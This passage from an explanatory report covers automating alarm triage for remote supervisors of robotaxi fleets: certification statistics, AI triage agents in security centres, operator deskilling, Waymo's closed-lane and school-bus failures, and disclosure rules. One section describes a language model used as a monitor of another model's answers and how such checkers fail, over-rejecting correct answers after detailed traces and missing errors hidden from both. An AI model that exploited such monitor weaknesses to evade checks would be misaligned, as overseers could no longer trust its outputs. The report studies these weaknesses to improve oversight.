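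The operator therefore needs a second limit, on the share of dangerous cases that the automation gets wrong. If 1 in 1,000 alarms that look routine is dangerous, 30,000 alarms contain about 30 dangerous cases. Even if the automation handles all 30 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is almost 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, and collecting that many would take more than two months. Recorded and simulated cases can shorten the wait, provided they resemble real ones.

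### Cases that share a cause

The 3/n rule treats each case as a separate test, but many alarms share a cause. If 20 vehicles raise alarms about the same badly mapped loading bay and the automation answers one correctly, it will probably answer all 20 correctly. The 20 answers then provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians estimate the loss as follows, where m is the number of cases per cause and r is the correlation between errors that share a cause:

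effective cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 30,000 cases include 20 per cause, and errors on cases with the same cause have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 10,300 independent cases. The upper bound is then almost 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the fleet would need 87,000 cases, or 19 days of routine alarms. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 30,000 cases would count as 1,500 and the bound would be 1 in 500.

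A test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster, so the operator has to assume a correlation or, more cautiously, count each location only once a day. The operator should also spread the test over different conditions. An error-free week in July provides no evidence about performance in snow, and 7,000 crossings of dark signals during one blackout are mostly evidence about performance in that evening's conditions.

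### Certified triage of intensive-care alarms

Syed and Yasaei applied this kind of test to hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. They used 5,037 recorded alarms from three American hospitals. Experts had judged 71% of them to be false. Their model uses heart and pulse signals to estimate whether an alarm is genuine. Their method then keeps the alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review.

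The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of suppressed alarms are genuine. The researchers calculated the upper bound with an exact formula, which gives approximately 3/n for a record without errors. If no suppression rule met the 5% limit, the system suppressed no alarms.

On the standard test set of 482 alarms, the simpler version of the system silenced an average of 74.8% of false alarms over three training runs. It also silenced two, three and one of the 137 genuine alarms in those runs, an average of 1.5%. All three runs obtained the guarantee when the researchers used the same data to choose a rule and to certify it, which their method allows. Two runs obtained it when the researchers used separate data for each task.

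Certification failed much more often in a larger internal test of 15 runs. The simpler version passed in 14 runs with shared data but only 6 with separate data. The result depended heavily on how many candidate rules the researchers considered.

| Candidate rules | Number of rules | Runs certified with separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and signal quality | 885 | 1 of 15 |
| Probability alone | 59 | 6 of 15 |
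| Set chosen to suit the data | 3 to 59 | 8 of 15 |

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the researchers held each candidate to a stricter standard. The same correction for 885 candidates would raise the fleet's requirement from 30,000 error-free cases to about 98,000. When the researchers skipped the correction and chose the rule that suppressed the most alarms while appearing to meet the 5% limit, that rule exceeded the limit on new data in two-thirds of the runs.

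A failed certification means only that the data could not show that the system would stay within the limit, not that the system exceeded it. The researchers estimate that the version with 885 rules would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to pass every time, and they had 1,555. None of the 15 runs could certify a limit of 2%.

The results also show why the two kinds of limit need to be separate. When the researchers relaxed the limit for suppressed alarms from 5% to 10%, the version with 885 rules silenced 16% of all genuine alarms, up from 2.4%. A hospital that looked only at the 10% limit might not expect to lose that many genuine alarms.

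A guarantee that holds overall can also fail for a subgroup. At the 5% limit, 7.5% of suppressed alarms without a usable pulse signal were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. A fleet could have the same problem with vehicles whose cameras are dirty. Its operator could choose not to automate answers to alarms from those vehicles, which would reduce automation only slightly if they are few.

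The guarantee assumes independent alarms, but the 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. The same rules passed when the researchers allowed for this, though they treat that check as approximate. They also worked only with recordings, so the study does not show how nurses would respond to the system on a ward.

### Results from security centres

Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, used AACT for six months on about 3.1 million live alerts. The software estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar ones in the past day, week and month. It closes alerts with low estimates and passes the rest on in order of priority.

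The software closed 61% of the alerts, including an estimated 1.36% of those worth investigating (the false-negative rate). To estimate that rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the software would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category so that common ones did not dominate. The analysts' answers also provided new training data, without which the software would have learned increasingly from its own decisions.

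Sophos puts wrongly closed alerts at fewer than one per customer per week. About 13% of an earlier set of the company's alerts led to an investigation. If the live alerts were similar, a rate of 1.36% would mean roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months. In all but two known cases, the same attack set off another alert that the software did pass on. Turcotte and colleagues trace both exceptions to wrong labels from analysts.

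A fleet has less protection of this kind. An intruder in a network may trigger many alerts over several days, but a vehicle may raise only one alarm about a school bus. A miss rate that is tolerable in a security centre could therefore be far too high for some vehicle alarms.

Newer systems use language models to investigate each alert. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several AI agents that choose a line of inquiry, collect evidence and reach a verdict. The reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of alerts caught, rose from 0.66 to 0.78 for alerts that needed action. The median time per alert also rose, from 45 to 152 seconds, which is too long for most vehicles in a blocked lane.

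It is unclear which error the system reduced, because the paper calculates its false-positive rate from alerts that the system wrongly classed as needing no action. These would normally count as misses. The system sensibly escalates an alert if any line of inquiry finds trouble, but it classes alerts with insufficient evidence as needing no action. A fleet should pass those alerts to a person instead.

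The agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* was faster, at 12.7 seconds per alert. It missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of five earlier approaches on the same 1,247 alerts. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless and the other seven were attacks. These results come from a fixed set of alerts, so AACT remains the better evidence about daily operation.

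### Using a second model as a checker

An operator might have a language model check the automation's answers, so that people see only those it rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such checkers respond to a trace, the first model's written account of its steps. In this experiment, a detailed trace made some checkers too quick to reject answers, though one might expect it to make them too quick to accept.

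Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see the reviews that revealed the error. The researchers varied how much detail the trace gave and whether each review included its restaurant's name. They analysed 4,551 judgements.

The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail. But when the reviews had no restaurant names, the checkers rejected 60% of correct recommendations with a detailed trace, up from 39% without one. Three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. The worst of them went from rejecting 58% to rejecting 96% with the longest trace, while two Claude Opus models changed little.

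In a fleet, each such rejection would send a correct answer back to a person. With 188 correct answers an hour, supervisors would have to review about 113 of them instead of 74. The rates for traffic scenes would differ, but an operator can easily measure them by giving the checker answers already known to be correct.

Labelling the reviews with the restaurant's name reduced false rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three susceptible models when the trace was longest. The equivalent for a fleet would be to mark each image with its vehicle, camera and time, and to leave out the first model's description of how careful it was. The checker's confidence is a poor safeguard, because the most suspicious model averaged 94% confidence when it wrongly rejected an answer and 95% when it correctly accepted one.

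The experiment did not test errors hidden from the checker. If both models receive the same blurred image, the checker may accept the first model's mistake, so it cannot replace human checks of a sample.

### Going live and handing back

The operator can start with one district in daylight and have supervisors approve each of the automation's answers before the vehicle receives it. Once that works, vehicles can act on the answers directly, and people can check a random sample afterwards.

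Checking 5% of the example fleet's routine alarms means about nine checks an hour, which take less than two minutes in total, but it catches only one error in 20. If a software fault raised the error rate to 1 in 1,000, these checks would take more than four days on average to catch the first error, and the automation would have made about 20 errors by then. The operator should check a larger share in the first weeks, after each update, and when the automation's confidence was barely above the threshold for answering.

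Managers may be reluctant to take a class of alarms back from automation that is saving money, so they should agree on the conditions for doing so before it goes live. The following rules are examples and assume a limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 answers.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One answer that endangers someone | Return the whole class to people immediately |
| Two harmful errors in a week's sample | Return the class until reviewers find the cause |
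| New cameras or driving software | Go back to shadow mode and replay recorded cases |
| Automation passes on twice as many alarms as usual | Look for a change in the streets or the sensors |

If the automation's error rate were exactly at the limit, a week's sample of about 1,580 checks would contain two or more errors only about 1% of the time, so two errors are good evidence that something has changed. A single error could still be due to chance and calls for a review.

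During an alarm flood, conditions may be new to the automation and it may make the same mistake on every alarm, but handing the class back to people would add to a queue they already can't clear. It is safest for the automation to keep handling alarms where a vehicle can wait at the kerb, and for the coordinator to approve any response that would move many vehicles.

### The work that remains

The share of alarms handed to automation overstates the work saved, because the easy alarms are handed over first. Suppose that routine alarms take 10 seconds each, hard ones take 50, and each kind makes up half of the total. The average is then 30 seconds, as in the example fleet. Automating every routine alarm removes half the alarms but only one-sixth of the work (10 of every 60 seconds).

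The handover reduces the offered load from 3.14 to 2.62 busy supervisors. With five people on duty, the mean wait drops from 4.4 to about 3.2 seconds. With four, it would be about 13 seconds, so an operator that wants to keep the mean wait below five seconds still needs five people.

Automating routine alarms might not save money either. The agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* cost 11 cents per alert to run. At that rate, handling 188 routine alarms an hour would cost about $21 and save 31 minutes of a supervisor's time. A small model built for one kind of vehicle alarm should be much cheaper, but the operator has to include the cost of checking it.

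Automating hard alarms brings larger savings but makes the operator more dependent on the automation. If the automation also handled 80% of the hard alarms, two supervisors could keep the mean wait under four seconds. If a faulty update then sent every alarm back to them, they would receive 377 an hour and could answer only 240. The queue would grow by 137 an hour until reserve supervisors arrived. An operator should automate a class of alarms only if it can provide enough people to take that class back, or if the vehicles can stop safely while they wait for help.

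### Harder cases and less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operators then have to handle the most difficult situations with less practice, because the automation does the daily work that used to maintain their skills.

She also suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. The same could happen in a fleet. Today's supervisors may notice at once when a blocked lane looks odd because they have seen thousands of ordinary ones, but supervisors who join after the handover will see only the odd ones.

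The example fleet's five supervisors would lose little practice at first. After the fleet automates the routine half of its alarms, each supervisor still answers about 38 hard alarms an hour, as many as before, and Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms give the people who handle them plenty of experience. The supervisors lose practice only on the automated class until the fleet operator automates hard alarms too or the vehicles stop raising them. Bainbridge's final irony then applies, which is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

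Experiments give some support to the concern. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared degrees of automation (DOA). More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but after it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

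The effect was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An alarm system makes that change when it answers the question itself instead of showing a supervisor an enlarged image of a stop arm. But only nine of the studies measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated aid kept working and could help the operators deal with the broken valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' ratings did fit the prediction. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces remains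 an open question.

The fleet differs from both cases because its remote supervisors already start every request with a new scene. They have less awareness to lose than someone who has been following one process, so the loss of skill is the greater concern.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains how a sensible organisation could let that skill decline. In the paper's mathematical model, people and an automated checker look for errors together. As the checker gets better, extra human skill improves the result less, so the organisation spends less on practice. The table shows the share of errors that three such organisations detect.

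| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from assumed values, not measurements. The organisation with the best checker still has the lowest expected cost because failures are uncommon in the model. A company that minimises its average losses could therefore end up with supervisors who are little use when the automation fails. Avoiding this requires a separate standard for how well people must perform without the automation.

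Evidence from real work is suggestive. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan caution that the study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did.

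### Keeping people in practice

An operator can still send some of the alarms in an automated class to people. Sophos used the sample it sent to its analysts to measure errors and collect training data. In a fleet, a sample could also keep supervisors familiar with ordinary scenes. Supervisors should answer these alarms without seeing the automation's answer or knowing that it has one. A 5% sample would give each of five supervisors about 15 routine alarms in an eight-hour shift, compared with 300 before the handover.

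Rotation provides more concentrated practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If each supervisor took all the fleet's routine alarms for ten minutes per shift, each would handle about 31 cases, and the automation would still handle about 90% of the class.

Neither method gives people enough experience of rare emergencies, so they also have to practise with recordings and simulations. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. For a supervisor, that could mean practising what to do when the camera footage, the map and the passenger's account all conflict.

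Tests should show whether the practice works. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors among correct cases and measuring how well people find them without help. With 100 cases of each kind, the estimate of a person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to detect a serious weakness but not a small decline from one month to the next. At 50 seconds per case, the test takes just under three hours.

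Some professions also set a minimum amount of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A fleet operator could set a minimum number of unaided answers for each class of alarms and adjust it according to the test results.

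Retraining after a failure comes too late. In an example by Gan and Gan, a team loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the required level until then, the team must start with 37% more skill than the minimum. In the meantime, supervisors can hold a vehicle whenever they are in doubt. In the model, accepting false alarms in 20% of harmless cases instead of 5% raises initial detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6%. On a road, however, the additional vehicles held would be standing in traffic.

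In the example fleet, automating the routine alarms saves about 4.2 hours of work per eight-hour shift. Practice would use about an hour and a quarter of that, or 30%, for the 5% sample, ten minutes of rotation for each supervisor and a quarterly test.

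## Finding failures that raise no alarm

When a vehicle misclassifies a scene with high confidence, it raises no alarm. Automated triage and a larger team can't catch these failures because both only handle alarms, so the operator has to find them some other way.

### A high threshold or a blind detector

A vehicle may fail to raise an alarm because the evidence of trouble fell just short of the threshold, or because its software misclassified the trouble as ordinary driving. Lowering the threshold helps in the first case but does almost nothing in the second, because there was no evidence to measure.

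The table shows the share of events that the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles would catch. The third column is for trouble that raises the software's score as much as in the threshold calculation (d′ = 3), and the last column is for trouble that doesn't change the score (d′ = 0).

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Caught if trouble raises the score | Caught if the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
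| 2.27 | 700 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 4,000 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

When d′ = 0, an alarm during real trouble is a coincidence, and catching half of the events would mean accepting 30,000 false alarms an hour. The only solution is a detector that responds to this kind of event.

Once an operator knows of a missed event, it can replay the recording and read the score. A score of 2.1 suggests that the detector responded to the event but the threshold was too high. A score near 0, the average for ordinary driving, suggests that the detector was blind to the event, because only about 1 in 740 real events would score below 0 if d′ were 3.

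A vehicle can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2026) concerns Waymo vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow down for a possibly impassable flooded lane but not stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo describes vehicles that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on because the software had determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. An operator could make the detection itself trigger an alarm, whatever the vehicle does next, but this would not catch a flood or bus that the software fails to detect.

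### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the company's autumn filing, recall 26E086.

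| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, vehicles drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on the 3,871 recalled vehicles and begins to resume freeway trips |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
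| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three vehicles enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited two events. Three robotaxis entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*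 dates these events to 5 and 6 November, so the three Burlingame vehicles are probably among the first eight entries in the recall, not the three of 9 November.

Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. At the end of November, according to Rivers, it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its vehicles off freeways. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that California's utilities commission voted on 3 December to allow robotaxi pick-ups at airports that consent. That vote did not concern the DMV's freeway order, and by 5 December there was no public report that the DMV had lifted the order.

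The public record does not establish whether any of these vehicles requested help. Neither Waymo's report on the spring events nor the accounts of the autumn recall mention a request. Waymo wrote that the vehicles in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which is consistent with a missing alarm, because a vehicle that has not recognised a closure has nothing to trigger a request for help with it.

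Other explanations are possible. Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A vehicle with the wrong priorities may have detected the cones and even sent a request. A supervisor might then have answered wrongly, as on East Oltorf Street in Austin, or too late, since a vehicle at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. Waymo's June changes also gave supervisors more ability to assist a vehicle inside a construction zone, but this doesn't show whether they had previously been asked to help there. Only the vehicles' request logs could settle whether the vehicles sent requests.

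The June software addressed both kinds of miss. It improved the recognition of construction zones, and it made vehicles respond to weaker evidence by slowing down when they detected that they might be in one. The autumn entries show that these changes were not enough.

### A monitor separate from the driving software

A second system on the vehicle can check the driving software's behaviour without relying on that software's confidence. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes one, called a dependability cage. It calculates a safe zone around the vehicle that must stay free of obstacles, and it checks the vehicle's behaviour against written safety requirements. For example, a requirement for a lane-change system forbids moving left when a vehicle behind in the left lane is travelling more than 5 metres per second faster. If the vehicle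 breaks a requirement, the cage alerts a remote control centre, where a person can take over some or all of the decisions.

The researchers tested the method in a laboratory and on a test track, with parcel delivery as the use case. The tests support the method's feasibility, but they don't show how often it would miss events in city traffic.

A monitor can act before any harm occurs, but it catches only breaches of requirements that someone has written and that it can measure. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, so a vehicle could drive along it at speed with nothing in its safe zone. To catch this, the monitor would have to recognise cones better than the driving software does, or get the closure's location from another source. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so comparing the vehicle's position with the road authority's list could have raised an alarm, but no list would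 include a police roadblock set up a minute earlier.

The monitor also has to fail in different circumstances from the driving software. At a threshold of 2.27, the example fleet misses 1.39 events an hour. A monitor that caught 80% of them would leave 0.28. If half of the misses came from dirty cameras that the monitor also used, and it caught none of those but 80% of the rest, 0.83 would remain. Separate sensors would avoid this but add to the price of every vehicle. The monitor would also raise false alarms, and at a rate of 0.1% of judgements it would send supervisors another 60 an hour.

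### Reviewing uneventful driving

An operator can have people review random samples of recorded driving in which no alarm sounded. Because the recordings are not chosen to look for expected problems, the reviewers may find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. The samples also give an unbiased estimate of how often failures occur without an alarm, provided the reviewers recognise them.

Serious failures are hard to find by sampling because they are rare. If Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week in the autumn, as it did in February 2026, the 11 autumn entries amount to about one per two million miles. Reviewers would need to sample about six million miles for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At an average of 20 mph, that is 300,000 hours of video, which would take one person working full-time about 15 years to watch at ten times normal speed.

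A review that finds no silent failures also does not prove that there are none. If reviewers watch 30,000 random minutes from the example fleet and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000 minutes. The fleet drives 60,000 minutes every hour, so it could still have six silent failures an hour.

Reviewers can save most of this effort by choosing recordings where a particular failure is likely. Suppose Waymo's vehicles had passed 5,000 freeway closures in the same period. The 11 entries would then amount to about 1 in 450 passages, and reviewers who watched roughly 1,400 passages would have a 95% chance of finding at least one entry. At 30 seconds each, that would take less than 12 hours. But a targeted review finds only what its designers were looking for, so an operator also needs to review some recordings at random.

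Both kinds have to continue after every software update. The school-bus failure in recall 25E084 appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how vehicles predict the behaviour of others. Reviewers would not have found it in video from July, however much they watched.

### Planted events

In a planted test, the operator knows what the vehicle should do, so it can count misses directly. It can stage a lane closure with traffic cones on a test track, or add one to recorded sensor data and replay it through the software. The operator can repeat replays thousands of times, but their usefulness depends on how realistic the added cones are. Staged events are more realistic but need vehicles, staff and a closed road.

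Waymo tested its software on the Austin school district's buses in December 2025 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The company told The Independent that it also worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns under different conditions (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). Even so, the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on 12 January.

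In the East Oltorf Street case, the supervisor made the mistake. A test with a staged bus would not reveal such a failure if it ended when the vehicle stopped. Operators should therefore sometimes run the test on a closed road and let the vehicle's request reach a supervisor who does not know it is a test. Even then, a test covers only the situations its designers have imagined.

### Reports from police and the public

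People outside the company see failures that its software has not registered, and their reports cost the operator little. In May 2026, a passenger told CBS News that his Waymo robotaxi sped up in a construction zone while police followed. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of public records obtained by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo vehicles. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi so that it contacts support.

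Such reports arrive after the event and depend on who happens to be watching. Austin's bus drivers had reported no Waymo violations when an incident in Atlanta prompted the school district to check video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that the video revealed violations (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The Atlanta incident had also led NHTSA to open an investigation after a media report.

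Official penalties are an even less complete record. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo vehicle make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver, so they told the company instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

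### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total, including failures on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. If one source finds a events, another finds b, and m events are on both lists, then:

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose an operator's video review finds 20 closed-lane entries in a month, police reports include 15, and 10 appear in both. The police reports then include half of the entries found by the video review. If they also include half of all entries, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different entries, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a 95% interval runs from the 25 known entries to about 36.

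The calculation assumes that the sources are independent and that every event has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The estimate is too low when both sources miss the same kind of event. Suppose another 20 entries happened at night on empty roads, where no police were present and the video was too dark to show the cones. The true total would be 50, but those 20 appear on neither list, so a, b and m stay the same and the estimate is still 30. A less extreme version of this is likely in practice, because both sources are more likely to record dramatic failures in busy places.

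The estimate also falls if one source informs the other. Suppose the police pass their reports to the operator, which adds the five it lacked to its own list. The operator's list then has 25 failures and the police list has 15, all of which appear on both. The estimate becomes 25, as if nothing were left to find. An operator should therefore freeze both lists before comparing them.

Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If reviewers fail to match two of the ten common events, it rises to 37.5. Matching can be hard even with good records. Waymo dates its first known school-bus failure of this type to 22 September 2025, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph and then continued. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a vehicle in Atlanta that stopped on the same date and then drove around the bus. The two accounts may describe the same event or different ones.

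For the school buses, two partial lists existed in late 2025. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) reports that Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the recalled behaviour and that the Austin district had documented 19 violations. Neither Waymo nor the district has published how many events appear on both lists. The citations may include some from other cities, and some may have come from the district's own cameras, so multiplying the two numbers would mean little. For the closed lanes, Waymo has published only its count of 11. Records kept separately by road crews or the Highway Patrol could provide the second list.

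## What regulators require and what operators disclose

Waymo's logs could show whether its vehicles requested help before they entered closed freeway lanes, but California does not require the company to publish them. Outsiders who want to judge how well a fleet handles alarms depend on what companies volunteer and what regulators make them report, and so far neither includes the number of alarms.

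### The seven replies to Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistance sessions occur per mile or trip, and what share of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Most were more open about transmission delays.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Longest delay | Reply on how often vehicles request help |
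|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Confidential, fast-changing and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | Not published | Shares for one type of request, but no total |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | Details could harm security or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | No direct answer, with a general reference to trade secrets |
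| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not published | A trade secret, and "not material" to judging the software |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | No figure |

Markey's office concludes from the range of delays that each company has set its own safety limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. May Mobility's worst-case delay is half a second, in which a vehicle at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres. The delay matters less when a supervisor advises a stopped vehicle, because the supervisor takes several seconds to decide anyway.

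The office also asks whether a long delay or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Delay probably did not contribute, because the supervisor was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the vehicle passed. The supervisor also probably had a US licence, because the half of Waymo's supervisors who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines.

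### Whether request counts measure safety

The companies have a good argument against judging safety by the number of requests. In the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles, raising the alarm threshold from 2.27 to 3.5 would cut alarms from about 705 an hour to 16 but increase misses from 1.4 to 4.2. A public ranking by number of requests would favour the more dangerous setting. May Mobility's objection also has some merit, because companies do not share a definition of a session. One might count every request and another only those that a person answered.

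For the same reason, Markey's office goes too far when it treats frequent requests as evidence that vehicles are less autonomous than companies claim. Waymo's vehicles request help even when they could confidently proceed. The share of sessions in which a person changes the driving plan would better show how much the vehicles depend on people, and the companies withheld that figure too.

But request counts matter for staffing. McNamara told Markey that Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to make sure it has enough people. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can check whether 70 people on duty are enough. Slow answers can affect public safety, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

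Trade secrecy is a reason to keep the figures out of a public letter, but not to withhold them from a regulator who can protect them. Several companies did not rule out confidential disclosure. Aurora offered a confidential briefing, Tesla proposed discussing other channels, and Waymo objected to sharing the data "without legal assurance of proper protections".

All seven companies also argued that the vehicle stays in control and would reject dangerous advice. This does protect against advice that conflicts with what the vehicle can detect, such as a path through a cyclist. It did not work in Austin, where the vehicle had sent the question because its own software could not answer it with confidence.

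Markey also requested details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident. The public learned of the supervisor's mistake from the NTSB.

### What followed in Washington

On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delays and reporting. It is unclear whether he has. His earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which his office announced in January, would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries, but its summary does not mention requests for help.

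Markey also urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. The agency has since focused on vehicles that obstruct emergency services. In July 2026 it told developers in writing that it had found "a clear pattern" of such interference, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that previews performance standards for automated driving but creates no binding duties.

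### California's rules in 2026

California's DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that set no limit on vehicles per supervisor. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes rules on response times, qualifications and reporting.

Since 1 July, companies have had to answer phone calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. An official near a vehicle must also be able to reach a person through the vehicle's audio link within 30 seconds. Under a related state law, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area after an emergency official asks it to.

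These limits address the worst communication failures of the blackout, when one dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes, but they do not cover how long a vehicle waits for an answer. During an alarm flood, a company could move supervisors from the vehicle queue to the phones and still comply with the rule while more vehicles got stuck.

The law also requires the person who answers the telephone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but does not define the term. Nobody could meet this requirement literally, but a coordinator with a map of stopped vehicles and open requests could meet a looser reading of it.

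Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for their tasks. The DMV told the committee that a foreign licence is acceptable. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points. Those who drive heavy trucks remotely may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the regulations set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles. A licence shows that someone knows how to drive, but judging an unfamiliar street through a camera also takes other skills.

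The new reporting rules replace "disengagement" reports, which recorded when test vehicles left automated mode. Companies must now report miles travelled, system failures and "immobilisations". An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it, in person or remotely. For each immobilisation, they must state how long the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other vehicles from the same company stopped at the same time.

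That last detail could reveal a shared cause, but the definition leaves out most long waits. Probably only around 60 to 70 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have counted as immobilisations, because the other vehicles eventually drove on by themselves. A vehicle that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for an answer would not count if it then drove away.

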